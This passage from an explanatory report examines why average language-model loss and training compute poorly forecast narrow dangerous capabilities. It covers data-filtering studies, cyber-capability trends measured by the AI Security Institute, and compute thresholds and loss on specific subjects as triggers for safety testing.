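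Loss on selected tokens is therefore most likely to be useful for comparing models that were trained in different ways. A test of it should include such models, because when models differ only in scale, training compute alone provides most of the information about their abilities.

### Which abilities it has forecast

Most of the evidence for selected tokens comes from models whose scores were already available:

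| Loss measured on | Ability | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out tokens | Average over 17 tasks | Forecast for a larger model, with errors of 0.05% to 3% |
| Correct answers to the benchmark | Standard benchmarks, separately | Forecast for larger models, with errors of about 6% to 7% |
| RHO-1's selected tokens | GSM8K and MATH problems | Fitted to five checkpoints of a training run |
| Tokens that need distant text | Long-context tests | Compared across existing models |
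| Web domains chosen by correlation | Eight benchmarks | Used to choose training text, not to forecast scores |

Among selected tokens, only the benchmark's own answers have been used to forecast how larger models perform. This approach requires a benchmark with known answers, and on the available evidence it predicted less accurately than computation alone. It also suits multiple-choice tests best. A program or long solution can be correct in many forms, so loss on one reference answer is a less obvious measure of success.

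The results on mathematics and long documents show that loss on a subset of tokens from ordinary text can track an ability that average loss doesn't reflect, but they don't show that it would have predicted the scores in advance. Researchers could first test this on the Pythia and OPT families, since they already have those models' losses on individual tokens at several sizes. They could choose tokens using the smaller models and forecast the largest models' scores. They would also need to test other families to check that the same tokens work for models trained on different text.

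## Why does average loss say little about a narrow dangerous capability?

Governments and developers want to know when a model becomes able to help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a weapon. The specialist knowledge for such tasks makes up very little of all writing, so a model can learn it while its average loss barely changes.

### One token in a million

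Suppose that text on a hazardous subject makes up one token in a million of a test set, and that the loss on these tokens falls from 3 nats to 1. The model now typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37% instead of 5%, which is a very large improvement on that subject. This lowers the mean loss over the whole test set by only 0.000002 nats.

Now suppose that the developer doubles the number of parameters. If the mean loss is 2.5 nats, the exponent is the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia, and there is no floor, the mean falls by

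2.5 × (1 − 2^(−0.083)) ≈ 0.14 nats

This is 70,000 times as much. The table shows how many extra parameters would lower the mean as much as the improvement in the subject does, for subjects of different sizes.

| Subject's share of the test set | Fall in the mean loss, in nats | Extra parameters with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.001% |

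Noise between training runs is also much larger than the smallest of these changes. Suppose models that differ only in their random seed have mean losses with a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, which is only 0.04% of the loss. The change of 0.000002 nats is 500 times smaller. A researcher comparing two groups of models would need about 500,000 runs in each group just to make the standard error of the difference as small as the change.

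Even without noise, the mean wouldn't show which tokens had improved. If commas make up 4% of the tokens, reducing the loss on each comma by 0.00005 nats lowers the mean by the same 0.000002 nats.

Averaging over the whole test set hides information that the individual token losses still contain. A test set of 660 million tokens, the size Kaplan and colleagues used, would contain about 660 tokens on the subject. If their losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, their mean has a standard error of about 0.12 nats, or somewhat more because tokens in the same document are related. A fall of 2 nats would therefore be easy to see if those tokens were averaged separately.

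### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that large models combine a predictable average loss with unpredictable specific abilities. Any one task is "a tiny slice" of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while average loss falls smoothly. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day.

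One of their examples is three-digit addition in GPT-3, an OpenAI model family from 2020. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Average loss would fall by only about 18% between the last two sizes, given the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found. In another example, a Google model with 68 billion parameters solved 6% of a set of programming problems, and a version with 138 billion solved 13%. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains.

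Exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look abrupt, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, and it probably contributes to these jumps. This matters less for judging danger, because someone using a model for a task usually needs the whole answer to be right.

OpenAI reported a similar mismatch when it released GPT-4 in 2023. It had closely forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but said that some abilities were still hard to predict. Its example was a betting task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which earlier models had got worse with size but GPT-4 did well. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this combination a source of risk, because predictable overall gains encourage developers to scale up while unpredictable details make it hard to anticipate the new model's abilities.

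Forecasts of single abilities have improved since then, but those by Krajewski and colleagues became reliable only above a certain amount of computation. If every smaller model fails at a dangerous task, forecasters have no trend to extend.

Developers may also not know which ability to look for. Ganguli and colleagues point out that some abilities go unnoticed until a user happens to give the model the right input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

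### Late learning, missing pieces and later training

Even if measured without noise, average loss would be a poor guide to a narrow dangerous capability, partly because models tend to learn rare material late. Most of the fall in average loss may come before a model makes much progress on a rare subject, so a developer who sees average loss levelling off can't assume that the model has stopped acquiring specialist knowledge.

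A capability may also require several skills or pieces of knowledge at once. If four steps of a task need only common skills and the fifth needs something rare, the model may fail almost every time until it learns the rare piece. When it does, the drop in average loss could be as small as in the one-in-a-million example.

Finally, a model's abilities can change after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The pretraining loss is fixed when that stage ends, but developers then train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't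 reason at length before answering. The two kinds of model differ in other ways too, but much of what distinguishes reasoning models comes from training that the pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model to perform. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government organisation, tests how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that its standard tests allow each model 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks, and it expects that performance would keep improving beyond that. A higher token limit can therefore turn a failure into a success without changing the model's parameters or its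 loss.

### Removing a subject from the training text

A more direct test of the connection between general performance and a narrow ability is to remove a subject from the training text and see whether general performance changes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could be misused. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, either with all the text or with suspect documents removed.

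One filter, a blocklist, rejected every document that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. A milder version sent those documents to a classifier, a smaller model that selected which ones to keep. Training had a main phase and a short final phase with more scientific and instructional text, and O'Brien and colleagues tried both filters in each phase.

They measured hazardous knowledge with questions from a public benchmark that uses harmless facts as proxies for dangerous ones. They measured general ability by averaging scores on four standard tests, which cover academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing the most likely ending to a description.

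| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Hazard-related questions | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Filtering removed roughly 60% to 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, while the general average changed by between −0.5 and +1.8 points. You couldn't tell from the last column alone which models were trained on the removed text.

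The small rises in the general average are probably not a benefit of filtering. Most of the largest rise came from the last-word test, where the score went from 47% to 54%. Without that test, that model's average was about 0.1 points above the unfiltered model's. The filters also removed much more than hazardous text, since the blocklist alone removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase. The benchmark tests factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm.

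In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the models still read these tokens but weren't trained to predict them, and in another, a placeholder replaced them.

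They then measured loss separately on medical, biological and other academic text. Using a method similar to that of Held and colleagues, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's medical loss. For the largest model, removing tokens had the same effect on medical loss as training with 7,000 times less computation, while removing documents had the same effect as training with about 30 times less.

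These multiples of computation correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. With the exponent of 0.04 that the quantization model implies for Pythia, 7,000 times less computation would raise the loss by about 42%, and 30 times less would raise it by about 15%. The 7,000-fold figure may also be an extrapolation, because the smallest model used only about 900 times less computation than the largest if the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual.

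The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on science, technology and the humanities hardly changed. Removing tokens slightly lowered scores on biology, the subject closest to medicine. These results confirm that the higher medical loss reflected a gap in knowledge.

Both studies deliberately removed a subject. In ordinary training, nobody does this, and loss on most subjects falls as the average falls. The experiments show that two models with similar general scores can differ greatly in one subject, but they don't show how often this happens between ordinary models.

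Removing a subject from a model's training data can block some later ways of gaining an ability much better than others. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they answered questions well if the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model connected to a search tool could answer questions on a subject it had never learned.

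### General and cyber trends in 2026

Recent commercial models show a similar contrast between general and specific progress. According to Epoch AI, its general index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Since September 2024 it has risen at a steady rate.

AISI's measurements of cyber ability did accelerate. They track a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

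Both measures are results of capability tests on finished models, not losses, so they include the effects of training after pretraining. They still illustrate the problem with averages, because a general index can stay on its trend while one ability rises above its own trend.

The contrast is less clear than it looks. Points on Epoch's scale and doublings of a time horizon are different units, so steady growth in one needn't mean steady growth in the other. The acceleration also may not be specific to cyber tasks, since results from the research organisation METR imply that the time horizon for software tasks has been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024.

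AISI's tests had also become too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests can't measure the limit of its ability. Few of those tasks have timings from human experts, and each trend is based on only a few models. But the estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is omitted, so the rapid growth itself is fairly certain. AISI says it is too early to know whether the two newest models are the start of a faster trend.

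### Loss and compute as triggers for testing

Average loss and training compute can still help decide which models to test more closely. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, and measuring average loss takes only one pass over a held-out text. Both track general ability, and a model with more general ability is more likely to have any particular capability.

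*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for using scale in this way. It noted that more training compute had reliably improved performance on many tasks, and predicted that further increases would account for a significant share of progress in the coming years. It also acknowledged that scaling laws have limits and called for research into predicting specific abilities before training.

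A compute threshold that triggers further testing doesn't have to predict the dangerous capability. If two models exceed it, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, testing may show that only the second is concerning. Testing the first wastes some time and money, but failing to test a dangerous model is a much more serious mistake, so it makes sense to set the threshold low.

Some laws work this way. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and address the risks, although it can contest the presumption. A 2025 California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires their largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. For comparison, each training run in *Deep Ignorance* used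 about 3×10²² operations.

Developers' own safety frameworks rely more on direct tests of ability. O'Brien and colleagues give two examples from 2025:

- Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons.
- OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

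In both cases, the company based its decision on what the model might help someone do, and not on a value of the loss.

Direct testing has since become more demanding. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported how well the model could exploit known software weaknesses without its production safeguards. Astra scored 100% on one of these tests, compared with 78.5% for the previous model. Because older weaknesses might have appeared in training data, OpenAI also built a test from weaknesses that became known between June and August 2026. AISI, a government body, also tests models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 advanced systems in areas including cyber security, chemistry and biology.

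A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model if the developer makes a hazardous subject a larger share of the training text. Suppose one model reads 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1% are about the subject, and another of the same size reads 1 trillion, of which 1% are. Both read 10 billion tokens on the subject, but the second uses a tenth of the compute.

Second, a model can improve after its first test. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had completed before. A developer that tests a model only once, when it crosses a threshold, would miss such a change. To catch it, the developer would have to repeat the tests when it trains the model further or gives it new tools.

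### Loss on one subject as an early warning

A developer could also measure loss on a set of texts about one hazardous subject, at every checkpoint and for every model size. Unlike average loss, this would not dilute the subject with unrelated text. If the set contains 100,000 tokens whose losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error is only about 0.01 nats, so even small improvements would be detectable.

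The most informative number would be the difference between the measured loss on the subject and the loss expected from the model's general progress. Suppose earlier models with an average loss of 2.0 nats had a loss of 2.4 on the subject, and a new model with the same average has a loss of 2.1 on it. The new model has learned an unusual amount about the subject for its general ability, which is a reason to test it sooner.

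Loss on a subject can reveal differences in knowledge before a question-based test can. Rathi and Radford found that even their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give a useful signal on medical exam questions, but loss on medical text already separated the filtered models from the unfiltered ones at smaller sizes.

No study has established how low a model's loss on a subject must be before the model becomes dangerous. There may be no such threshold, since the same knowledge could be harmless in one model and dangerous in another that can use tools. Loss on text about the subject might also stay level and then drop suddenly, which is a general problem with forecasting from narrow sets of tokens.

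The choice of test text also matters. Most words in a technical article are ordinary, so a model could lower its loss on the subject just by becoming better at academic writing. To prevent this, Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their test texts as well as unrelated documents. The texts would have to be newer than the training data, for the same reason that OpenAI built a new test. Publishing hazardous texts would be dangerous, so a developer or government would have to keep them private or use a harmless substitute. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out.

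Their models could be used for a first test of the idea. They have published versions trained with and without filtering, most with checkpoints from during training. Researchers could measure each version's loss on texts about the removed subject and check whether it predicts scores on the hazard-related questions better than average loss or the amount of training does. If it does, they could find when in training this loss begins to fall and how much later the scores rise above chance. The warning would be useful only if that delay were long enough for a developer to run direct tests and add safeguards.

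A high loss on a dangerous subject would not show that a model is safe. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would probably have a high loss on texts about the removed subject, but they could still answer questions about it when the prompt included the right passage.
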